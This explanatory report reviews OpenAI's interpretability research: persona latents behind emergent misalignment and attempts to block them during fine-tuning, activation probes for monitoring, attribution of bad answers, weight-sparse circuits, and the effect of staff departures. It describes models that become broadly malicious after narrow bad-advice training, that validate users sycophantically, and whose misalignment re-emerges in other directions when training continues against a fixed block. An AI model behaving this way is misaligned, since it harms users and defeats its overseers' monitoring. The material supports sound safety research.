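All these rates depend on a narrow test. Vetter and colleagues used eight questions, with 30 answers to each, and had a language model judge the answers. They cited criticism that such tests are unrealistic and sensitive to the chosen thresholds. The comparison with random latents is more reliable than any single percentage because it used the same test for both groups.

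### Blocking the latents during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a similar search to prevent misalignment. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and identified 20 latents at one layer that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice while penalizing any increase in the harmful latents above their level $z_i^{\text{base}}$ in the original:

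$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; z_i - z_i^{\text{base}}\bigr)^2$$

For latents that fall during misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The weight λ sets the penalty's strength, and the sum is averaged over the tokens in the training answers.

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40 percent of the answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 percent, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the penalized layer, misalignment fell to 3 percent with little loss of coherence.

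The 20 latents came from financial advice, but blocking them also reduced misalignment in models trained on bad advice in other areas or on insecure code. Across six areas, blocking them removed an average of 93 percent of the misalignment. The models still gave the bad advice they had been trained to give, only about 4 percent less reliably. The persona latents therefore control the spread of bad behavior more than the narrow behavior the models were trained on. Blocking random latents had much less effect or none.

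Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed, without editing activations, that a model learns much less general misalignment if training can't strengthen these latents. This is stronger evidence than steering, which pushes a model into a state it might never reach by itself.

When the researchers trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so changes to those layers weren't needed to get around the block. While the trained model was writing its answers, they replaced its activations at the blocked layer with the original model's, and the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was thus already present at that layer, in directions that the 20 latents did not cover. A new search found more latents there, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. Training against a fixed list of latents may therefore teach a model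 to represent the same behavior in another way.

### Finding the direction without an autoencoder

OpenAI's researchers wrote that, in their experience, the autoencoder helped them make progress more quickly than simpler ways of finding directions, but they did not measure this. In the same month, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a similar direction in an open model by taking the difference between its average activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones. This calculation doesn't require a dictionary with millions of latents. Wang and colleagues reported that adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and that removing it improved many different misaligned models.

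Nadaf, an independent researcher, used another simple contrast on Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected the supposed speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarized these differences as a four-dimensional part of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The four parts overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

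Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7 percent to 0, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45 percent. This supports OpenAI's claim that the persona exists before the harmful training, but Nadaf studied a chat model and so can't say whether the persona formed during pretraining.

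The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, unlike Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty, so it may have prevented the misalignment partly by making the bad data harder to learn. Nadaf also failed to reproduce Betley and colleagues' comparison with the security course. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8 percent after training on the educational version. Results from one model of this size may not apply to GPT‑4o.

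These methods take less compute than an autoencoder but, like linear probes, only work if researchers already know what to look for. Soligo and colleagues needed answers already sorted into aligned and misaligned, and Nadaf had to start with the idea that a reckless character was involved. OpenAI also needed prompts that brought out the bad behavior, but nobody had to suggest that sarcasm might be part of the explanation.

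## What else did OpenAI's interpretability researchers try after 2024?

Besides the persona work, OpenAI's interpretability researchers published at least three projects in 2025. Henk Tillman tested whether autoencoder latents help monitor GPT‑4o. Tom Dupré la Tour looked for a better way to find the latents behind a bad answer, and Leo Gao trained small models whose connections people can read directly. All three researchers had worked on the GPT‑4 autoencoder, and Dan Mossing co-wrote each publication.

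### Monitoring GPT‑4o's activations

AI companies often use one AI system to check what another writes. Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared four ways of doing this with GPT‑4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*.

| Method | What the monitor reads | Labeled examples | Extra run of GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Its scores for "Yes" and "No" when asked, for example, whether a passage contains harassment | Not needed | Yes |
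| Plain probe | Activations at the last token of the passage | Needed | No |
| Prompted probe | Activations at the last token, after the model has read both the passage and the question | Needed | Yes |
| Autoencoder probe | The highest value of each latent anywhere in the passage | Needed | No |

The plain and autoencoder probes need no extra run because they can use activations that GPT‑4o already computes while writing its answer. The autoencoder had about half a million latents and used the top-k recipe with *k* = 64. OpenAI trained it on the base model and then on chat conversations, but not on data chosen for these tasks. The autoencoder probe used only the 1,000 latents whose highest values differed most between positive and negative examples.

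The researchers tested the methods on 2,610 passages that experts had labeled by hand for harassment and violence, on GPT‑4o's answers to difficult factual questions, and on movie reviews. Prompted probing did best overall. It learned the most from few labeled examples and about matched the autoencoder probe when examples were plentiful. The autoencoder probe generally beat the plain one, so latents were the better choice when an extra run of the model would take too much compute. Combining prompted probing with the autoencoder brought little further improvement.

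Movie reviews were an exception. When examples were scarce, the autoencoder probe did worse than the probes that read the last token. The researchers suspected that the model had already gathered the review's sentiment at that token, so taking the maximum over the whole passage mostly added noise. Reading the latents only at the last token improved the result.

All the probes detected wrong factual answers much better than asking the model did. However, the researchers kept only questions that GPT‑4o had answered correctly five times out of five or not at all, so a probe could also do well by recognizing hard questions, without detecting anything about the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model detects its own errors but fails to report them.

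Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test between single messages and conversations. In two of the four comparisons, the autoencoder probe generalized worse than a plain probe that did equally well on familiar data. Prompted probing generalized at least as well as the plain probe in all four. These results agree with earlier ones from outside OpenAI, although Tillman and Mossing found latents more useful overall than Google DeepMind or Kantamneni's group had.

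The choice of baseline may explain part of that disagreement. The autoencoder probe used the whole passage, while the plain probe used one token. Taking the average or maximum of the raw activations over the passage did not help the plain probe, but Tillman and Mossing did not test the more flexible whole-passage probes that had done well in the outside studies. Their results therefore show that latents are a convenient way to collect information from a passage, but not whether they are the best way.

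OpenAI may not need these probes for ordinary content moderation. Tillman and Mossing mentioned that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods, though they had not tested this formally. They probably also underestimated how well asking the model directly can work, since they put little effort into wording the questions and did not let the model reason before answering. They thought probes would be most useful where nobody plans to train a dedicated monitor, such as for detecting misalignment in a very capable model.

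### Ranking latents by their effect on an answer

The model diffing that found the persona features starts with the latents whose activity changed most during fine-tuning. This selection can include latents that don't cause the bad behavior and miss ones that do but changed less. Diffing also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) proposed ranking a single model's latents by their estimated effect on a bad answer.

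To measure how much a latent contributed to a model's malicious answer, a researcher could move the activations along the latent's direction back to their average level and see how much less likely the answer becomes. That takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and OpenAI's autoencoder had about 2 million. The researchers instead estimated the effect from the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a tiny change in the activations, so they could score all the latents with one gradient calculation.

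Write $x_t$ for the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{x}$ for the average activation over many prompts, $v_i$ for the latent's decoder direction and $g_t$ for the gradient of the answer's loss. The latent's attribution at that token is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot v_i)\,\bigl((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot v_i\bigr)$$

The first factor measures whether activity in this direction makes the answer more likely, in which case the gradient is negative. The second measures how far the activations are above their average in this direction. If $x_t \cdot v_i$ is 3, the average is 1 and $g_t \cdot v_i$ is −0.2, the attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Returning the activations to their average in this direction would raise the answer's loss by about 0.4. If the activations measured 10 in another latent's direction but that direction had no influence on the answer, its gradient would be 0 and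 so would its attribution. Model diffing might still rank that latent near the top.

Some latents make almost any answer to a prompt more likely. To remove their influence, the researchers had the model answer the same prompt several times and picked one bad answer and one acceptable one. They averaged the attribution over the prompt's tokens for each answer and took the difference:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{\delta}_i^{\,\text{bad}} - \bar{\delta}_i^{\,\text{good}}$$

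The activations over the prompt are the same in both cases, because the model has not yet written anything. Only the gradients differ, so a latent gets a high score if it is unusually active on the prompt and favors the bad answer over the good one. The estimate is unreliable when the gradient changes a lot between the actual activations and the average.

The first test used a model that had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI fine-tuned it on inaccurate health advice. The researchers used 35 pairs of answers to select the 100 highest-scoring latents. Many of these latents had directions that pointed toward the model's internal vectors for words such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". The researchers then steered the misaligned model away from each latent, steered a separate, well-behaved model toward it, and had GPT‑5 grade the answers.

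These 100 latents included more that changed the amount of misalignment, in both directions, than the 100 that model diffing ranked highest. Their average effect was also larger. The pattern was the same in a second test, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

Attribution ranked the same latent first in both tests. It was also the strongest latent on either list for steering toward bad behavior, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The first figure must be in percentage points, since the model had shown no misalignment before steering. The researchers called the latent the "provocative" feature because it is most active in long, emotional political arguments and made the steered model aggressive and incendiary.

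Malice and excessive agreement seem to be different faults, so a shared cause is surprising. Attribution had ranked the latent first using answers that the models gave without steering, which suggests that the latent contributed to those answers. Steering alone would be weak evidence of a shared cause, because a strong push toward extreme language could produce both faults artificially.

Dupré la Tour and Mossing expected attribution to have a bigger advantage over model diffing after broader training, when many latents change for harmless reasons, but they did not test this. Attribution also requires examples of the bad behavior and a way to recognize it, so model diffing is still useful for finding changes that nobody was looking for.

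### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Attribution estimates how much a latent matters but doesn't show how the model computes it. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem with the GPT‑4 autoencoder in 2024.

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by linking latents from different layers into circuits, which are sets of connected parts that perform a task together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) objected that these circuits hide complicated computations that people only partly understand. Such a circuit may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of latents as well as the model's mechanism. Gao and colleagues also noted that one earlier method needed thousands of latents and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behavior.

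To solve this, they trained models that were simpler from the start. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary, or dense, transformer are nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of other units. In the sparsest of the new models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to just a few entries of the residual stream, which made it harder for training to spread a concept over many units.

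The training rule is similar to the top-k rule but applies to weights instead of latents. After each update, it keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The models started out dense, and the researchers usually lowered the number of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of the units to be active at a time, because some sparsity in the activations helped.

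The contributions list in the GPT‑4 paper already credits Gao with early explorations of circuit sparsity, but it doesn't specify whether he was training models with sparse weights by then.

### Twenty tasks in Python

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code that the base versions of GPT‑4 and GPT‑4o had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the models had eight layers and could read 256 tokens at a time. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In others, it has to tell a list from a dictionary, or remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

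For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. They froze units at their average activity, leaving only as many working as the model needed to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the correct token. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining units.

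Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, on average, than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. The researchers also tried removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. By this test, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. But freezing units at their average is a fairly lenient test. In early experiments, the circuits performed much worse when the researchers replaced the supposedly irrelevant units' activity with values from other text.

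### Circuits that people can read

The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and nine edges. In an early layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

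This circuit fills the gap that OpenAI acknowledged in 2024. It consists of the model's own units connected by the model's own weights, so a reader can follow every step from the input to the prediction. An autoencoder might find a latent for "inside a double-quoted string" but would not show how the model computes it.

Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, instead of counting brackets exactly, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The averaged signal should fade in a long list, and when the researchers tested the complete model, it did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

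Predicting a failure that nobody had seen is a harder test of an explanation than finding a plausible label for a latent. But the researchers had chosen this circuit and the two others they studied closely because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Gao and colleagues described the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, in less detail. They believed that one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and that another later uses the name to retrieve the type.

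Even among these simple cases, the circuits quickly became harder to read. The four main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. They thought that circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. In more complex tasks, many units still had several meanings, though less so than in dense models.

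*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time in one of OpenAI's sparse models for code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and a small dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. This supports the central idea of the OpenAI work, that sparse training simplifies individual connections as well as the circuits for a few chosen tasks.

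### The cost in capability and compute

Sparsity makes a model less capable. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits shrank but the model predicted code less well. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. They did not manage to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

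A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one of similar capability, both to train and to run. Some of this overhead is fixable, since many neurons died during training and the code was not designed for speed. The rest comes from the hardware, because GPUs do most of their work in special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units are inefficient for matrices whose nonzero entries are scattered at random. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units handle about 989 trillion operations per second, and everything else on the chip handles about 60 trillion.

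The researchers concluded that weight-sparse models would probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and that training an interpretable frontier model this way would be infeasible. The GPT‑4 autoencoder had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it worked on a commercial model but only partially described one layer.

### Bridges to dense models

To apply the method to an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". A bridge before each attention step, and before each other computation in a layer, translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Mathematically, each bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

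The bridges alone would show only that the two models contain similar information. To make the computations also match, the researchers ran text through the first part of one model, used a bridge to switch to the other, and trained the sparse model to keep the final prediction close to the dense model's. They did this in both directions and at every bridge. A sparse model that reached the right answer through different steps would do badly, because the dense model could make little use of its intermediate activations.

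They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. First they gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the signal for the type of quotation mark to its value for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second experiment, editing the signal that a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

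These experiments suggest that the edited signals also exist in the dense model. They are weaker evidence that the dense model processes those signals through the same circuit, since steering can work even if the circuits differ. Some indirect evidence suggests that the two kinds of model behave similarly. Tokens that are hard for one to predict are mostly hard for the other, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points.

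The researchers saw two ways forward. One was to build readable models up to about the level of GPT‑3 and look for circuits that might recur in frontier models. The other was to bridge a frontier model only on a narrow, important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. OpenAI called the work "a very ambitious bet" in its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). It also wrote that reverse engineering a model's computations had so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but it considered relying on that reasoning alone brittle.

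### Model internals in OpenAI's products

OpenAI uses activations to monitor models that it sells. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models released in July, the company added "activation classifiers" to the two more capable ones, Sol and Terra. These classifiers monitor the model while it writes about sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer before it is finished.

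The card's introduction doesn't mention autoencoders, so it gives no basis for crediting this safeguard to the work on GPT‑4. A plain probe is also an activation classifier, and training one doesn't require the Superalignment team's method. A year earlier, Tillman and Mossing had shown that both kinds of probe can work on an OpenAI model without an extra run.

Using a model's internals to stop harmful answers is also different from inspecting them before deciding whether to release the model. The introduction to the GPT‑5.6 card lists the six things OpenAI considered most important to know about the launch, including the models' cybersecurity abilities, the safeguards, and the search for jailbreaks. The classifiers are the only item that involves activations, and none of the six describes a search for hidden goals or deception inside the model.

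Such a search could supplement tests of behavior, which OpenAI has acknowledged have limits. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026, the company added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advised readers to consider those results together with the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring and the evidence on whether the model could tell it was being tested.

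## How much did the turmoil limit what the project delivered?

The GPT‑4 paper lists what each of its nine authors did, and some contributed much more than others. Comparing that list with their later careers helps show what OpenAI lost when people left and what it kept.

### Who did the work, and who stayed

Leo Gao wrote the code that trained the autoencoders and worked on the GPU systems that made the largest ones possible. He also ran most of the scaling and design experiments and designed the probe test. Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu were the other core researchers. Gabriel Goh, Rajan Troll and Alec Radford mainly advised. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, and neither appears in the paper's list of contributions as having run experiments or written code.

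| Author | Part in the 2024 paper | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Training code, GPU systems, most scaling and design experiments, probe test | First author of OpenAI's sparse-circuits paper in November 2025 |
| Tom Dupré la Tour | Shrinkage, Multi-TopK, the Gated and ProLU comparisons, GPT‑2 layers | Co-wrote OpenAI's persona paper in June 2025 and its attribution study in December |
| Henk Tillman | Token-pattern explanations, recording of activations, search for interesting latents | First author of OpenAI's monitoring study in 2025 |
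| Jeffrey Wu | Ablation tests, viewer, management of the core researchers | Left by August 2024 |
| Gabriel Goh | Suggested top-k, advised on training | Not an author of the 2025 studies |
| Rajan Troll | Advised on training, scaling and systems | Not an author of the 2025 studies |
| Alec Radford | Suggested the irreducible loss term, advised on the probe test and scaling | Not an author of the 2025 studies |
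| Jan Leike | Led the Superalignment team | Resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Led the Superalignment team | Left in May 2024 and later had his own AI company, SSI |

The three advisers weren't authors of OpenAI's 2025 interpretability studies, but that doesn't show whether they had left the company. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) reported Leike's move to Anthropic on May 28, about two weeks after he resigned.

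Three of the four core researchers kept publishing on interpretability at OpenAI. Between them they had written the training code, built the competing designs and worked on recording the activations, so OpenAI still had people who knew how to train another large autoencoder. Gao mattered most, because he had done most of the engineering and did not follow Leike out of the company.

### What was left to do in May 2024

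Most of the research must have been finished when the leaders resigned, because the paper came out three weeks later. The researchers could hardly have trained dozens of small autoencoders, used them to choose settings for the 40-billion-token run, and then completed and evaluated that run in that time.

The researchers were still working on the manuscript after OpenAI dissolved the team. Their reference list shows that they consulted two web pages on May 21 and May 24, and they took their definition of a dead latent from a paper Anthropic published on May 21. In the acknowledgments, they thanked Leike and Sutskever for creating the research environment that made the work possible, and David Farhi "for supporting our work after their departure". They didn't say what Farhi's support involved, but it evidently helped them finish.

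The resignations came too late to affect the top-k method or most of the experiments. If turmoil reduced what the 2024 paper achieved, it did so earlier, in the six months after the board crisis. Otherwise, any damage was to later work.

### Compute

The clearest limit on the paper was a shortage of compute, which the researchers gave as their reason for not finishing the run with 16 million latents. Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs. The two accounts are consistent, but neither confirms the other, because Kahn's article doesn't mention autoencoders and Gao and colleagues didn't say who had limited their compute.

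If the trends from smaller autoencoders held, training the GPT-4 autoencoder to convergence would have taken 56 to 290 billion tokens, or 1.4 to 7 times as much compute as the researchers used.

But the size of the dictionary was their own choice. Training cost per token is roughly proportional to the number of latents, so the compute they spent on 40 billion tokens would have covered about 160 billion tokens for an autoencoder with 4 million latents. By the same trends, an autoencoder of that size needs

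$$\frac{56}{4^{0.65}} \approx 23 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{290}{4^{0.65}} \approx 118 \ \text{billion tokens}$$

On this estimate, the team could have finished training a dictionary of 4 million latents on the same budget. But they presented the large run as a demonstration that the method scales, and 16 million latents made a more impressive demonstration, even with training unfinished. A team with several times the compute might have chosen an even larger dictionary and also stopped training early.

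The persona work a year later took the opposite approach, training an autoencoder with an eighth as many latents on 3.4 times as many tokens. Latents multiplied by tokens came to about 43 percent of the GPT‑4 figure, which is only a rough measure of compute because OpenAI hasn't published the width of either model's activations. Still, it suggests that interpretability researchers could get substantial compute after the Superalignment team was gone, and that they used it on a dictionary small enough to train properly.

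More compute would probably have let the project finish a run. It is less clear that the turmoil caused the shortage, because Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the team was already short of compute before the board crisis. If it was, the main cause was how OpenAI set its priorities, and the crisis at most made the shortage worse.

A finished run also would not have removed weaknesses such as feature absorption and dependence on the random seed, which researchers elsewhere found in autoencoders unaffected by the turmoil at OpenAI.

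### People

Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. That is a severe loss for the field as a whole, but the estimate covers many kinds of work. Wu was the only known departure among the core autoencoder researchers.

Wu's departure was more than a quarter of the loss, because he managed the other three. He also ran the ablation tests, built the infrastructure for the quality measures and wrote the website for the online viewer. At launch, the viewer covered only 65,536 of the GPT‑4 latents, or about one in 256, and showed them on a public collection of text instead of OpenAI's own training data. Wu was presumably best placed to extend it.

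Wu probably stayed in the field. The page *Jeff Wu* on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, lists *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review, though the page might be about a different Jeff Wu.

One line of work may have stalled when Wu left. In 2024, he and Cathy Yeh, a colleague who wasn't one of the paper's authors, used attribution to look for safety-relevant latents. OpenAI published a fuller method of this kind only in December 2025, when Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing compared the latents behind good and bad answers. The eighteen-month gap could be because the project lost its main researcher, or because the researchers had no good test case until they had fine-tuned models that misbehaved. The published record doesn't show which.

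OpenAI also lost some of the people who had helped with the project. William Saunders, who had made an early version of the viewer, and Steven Bills, who had discussed autoencoders with the researchers, had both left by late August 2024. Mossing, whom Gao and colleagues thanked for discussions and comments on a draft, stayed and co-wrote all of the 2025 studies.

AI companies constantly recruit each other's staff, so keeping three of four core researchers for at least most of a year is a decent record. The departures probably slowed the work, perhaps by several months, but didn't end it.

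### Support from above

Losing Sutskever mattered mainly because he had been able to argue for the team's compute, so it would be wrong to count the loss of leadership and the shortage of GPUs as separate harms. If executives refused the team's requests because Sutskever was no longer there to press them, the one run left unfinished is evidence of both problems.

The researchers kept some senior allies. They thanked Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, for discussions about autoencoders. Johannes Heidecke, who became head of safety systems in 2024 according to The Next Web, co-wrote the persona paper. OpenAI also kept a named group for the work. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Interpretability* placed an interpretability team within Safety Systems and described the team's interest in using internal representations to understand models and in building models whose representations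 are easier to understand. These interests closely match the persona research and the sparse models.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect" at OpenAI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had more say over what was appropriate to publish. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

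If the first claim is right, the published papers understate what OpenAI's researchers found. But the interpretability papers don't look censored. Wang and colleagues published the helpful-only GPT‑4o's suicide recommendations, which a communications department would be unlikely to choose to publish. One candid paper can't show what the company held back, but it is evidence against a general ban on embarrassing results.

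The larger plan to use interpretability to help check an automated AI researcher probably disappeared. The studies from 2025 address narrower problems, and researchers without the team's mandate may have had less reason to pursue the plan. But the autoencoders were also far from good enough for it in 2024, because so many GPT‑4 latents lacked a clear meaning. Even a well-supported team might have had to start with smaller problems.

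### The year before the next paper

The persona paper came out a year after the GPT‑4 autoencoder and used a much smaller dictionary, so at first sight the project seems to have lost momentum.

The date is weak evidence of delay, because Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment only in early 2025, and OpenAI's researchers explained it with an autoencoder within a few months. They had also been working on other projects, including the monitoring study. A larger, calmer group might still have published something important in the second half of 2024.

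The smaller dictionary was also trained on more tokens and much longer passages, which dealt with two problems that Gao and colleagues had listed. That would be a reasonable trade for a researcher who wanted useful latents and no longer had to demonstrate scale. The dictionary was large enough for researchers to find the toxic persona with it.

The 16-million-latent dictionary itself seems to have had no later use. OpenAI's studies from 2025 used other dictionaries or none, although the company had said it planned to test the features it had found for monitoring and steering frontier models. The turmoil may be part of the reason. A simpler reason is that a dictionary works for only one layer of one model, and OpenAI had presented GPT‑4o a few weeks before the paper on GPT‑4 appeared. Resuming the run would have meant using scarce compute on a model the company was about to replace.

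Gao's technical objections to circuits built from autoencoder latents also help explain why he turned to models with sparse weights. Those objections would have been a reason to change methods even in a stable team.

OpenAI's researchers may have had doubts about autoencoders too. Wang and colleagues called the persona work "a positive update for us" on the usefulness of such methods, which suggests they had expected less. If they had become sceptical in the meantime, as many others in the field had, this would explain some of the lack of follow-up without reference to the company's politics.

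Commercial pressure is another possible cause. Jerry Tworek, who had worked at OpenAI since 2019, left because he wanted to do risky fundamental research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He thought this was no longer possible at a company that puts measures such as user growth first, and that organization charts at the big AI companies determine which research people can do. If he is right, interpretability would have met resistance even without a board crisis. The sparse models are a counterexample, however, because OpenAI funded that research without an obvious use for it in a product.

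The evidence for a general loss of momentum is weak. The turmoil may well have contributed to the quiet second half of 2024, but it is a poor explanation for the smaller dictionary or the move to sparse weights.

### Reorganization after 2024

OpenAI kept rearranging its safety staff. Its mission alignment team had a different job from Superalignment, despite the similar name. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. TechCrunch, as quoted on the website Ftrain, said the team communicated this mission to the public and to employees. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. There is no sign that this set back interpretability research.

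In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and Heidecke left, The Next Web reported. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organization under a research leader. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, among the other recent departures. It also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization.

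In October, Financial Express reported a further dispute in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The fired researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage employees from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns.

This came too late to limit the autoencoder work of 2024 or the studies of 2025, which were already out, but it could affect what comes next, since an interpretability team inside Safety Systems depends on whoever runs that organization. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cited a Financial Times report that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. It also gave an argument in their favor, that a central risk team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while researchers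 who sit with the engineers can act on what they find. The persona paper is a modest example of this benefit, because the researchers could study GPT‑4o before and after fine-tuning and had access to its original training data.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The best way to test the effect of the turmoil would be to compare OpenAI with a similar laboratory that had none, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Its interpretability team stayed together, and after training autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet it moved on to circuits that link latents in different layers. It also developed crosscoders, which are autoencoders that can cover several layers or models at once. Wang and colleagues suggested that crosscoders might be necessary for studying longer training than theirs. Their method of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning drew partly on earlier work by Anthropic's researchers.

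Anthropic's more stable team does seem to have gone further with autoencoders, but it had also started further ahead. Its October 2023 autoencoder paper, published the month before OpenAI's board crisis, had 25 authors, while OpenAI's 2024 paper had nine, only four of whom did the core research. With a larger group that had already published on the subject, Anthropic would probably have led in 2025 whatever happened to Sutskever. Anthropic also had technical trouble despite its stability, including many dead latents in its largest dictionary.

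Google DeepMind's example is evidence against blaming the turmoil. Its researchers gave technical reasons for lowering the priority of autoencoders. Their decision shows that disappointment with the technique can be enough to make a capable team pull back, though not that it changed OpenAI's course.

Comparing three laboratories can't show how much the turmoil limited the project, because they differed in too many ways at once. Anthropic had a stable team, but it also had more people on the problem and a longer record with this method, and any one of these could have produced the same pattern. There is also no common scale for what each laboratory delivered. A laboratory might stop enlarging dictionaries because it failed to follow through or because the evidence gave it good reason to stop, and counting papers would not distinguish the two.

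The three groups also influenced one another. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which weakened one lab, strengthened the other and widened any gap between them. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic commented on a draft of the GPT‑4 paper, and Gao and colleagues thanked researchers from both rival labs for discussions. All three groups read the same negative results as they appeared.

The evidence from within OpenAI is more useful than the comparison, and it suggests the turmoil had a limited effect. It probably delayed the project somewhat and may have kept the team from finishing the GPT‑4 run, but the technique's weaknesses did more to limit what researchers could do with the latents. Records of the team's compute before and after November 2023 would help test the claims about the delay and the unfinished run, especially if they showed whether anyone asked to continue the run and who turned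 the request down.
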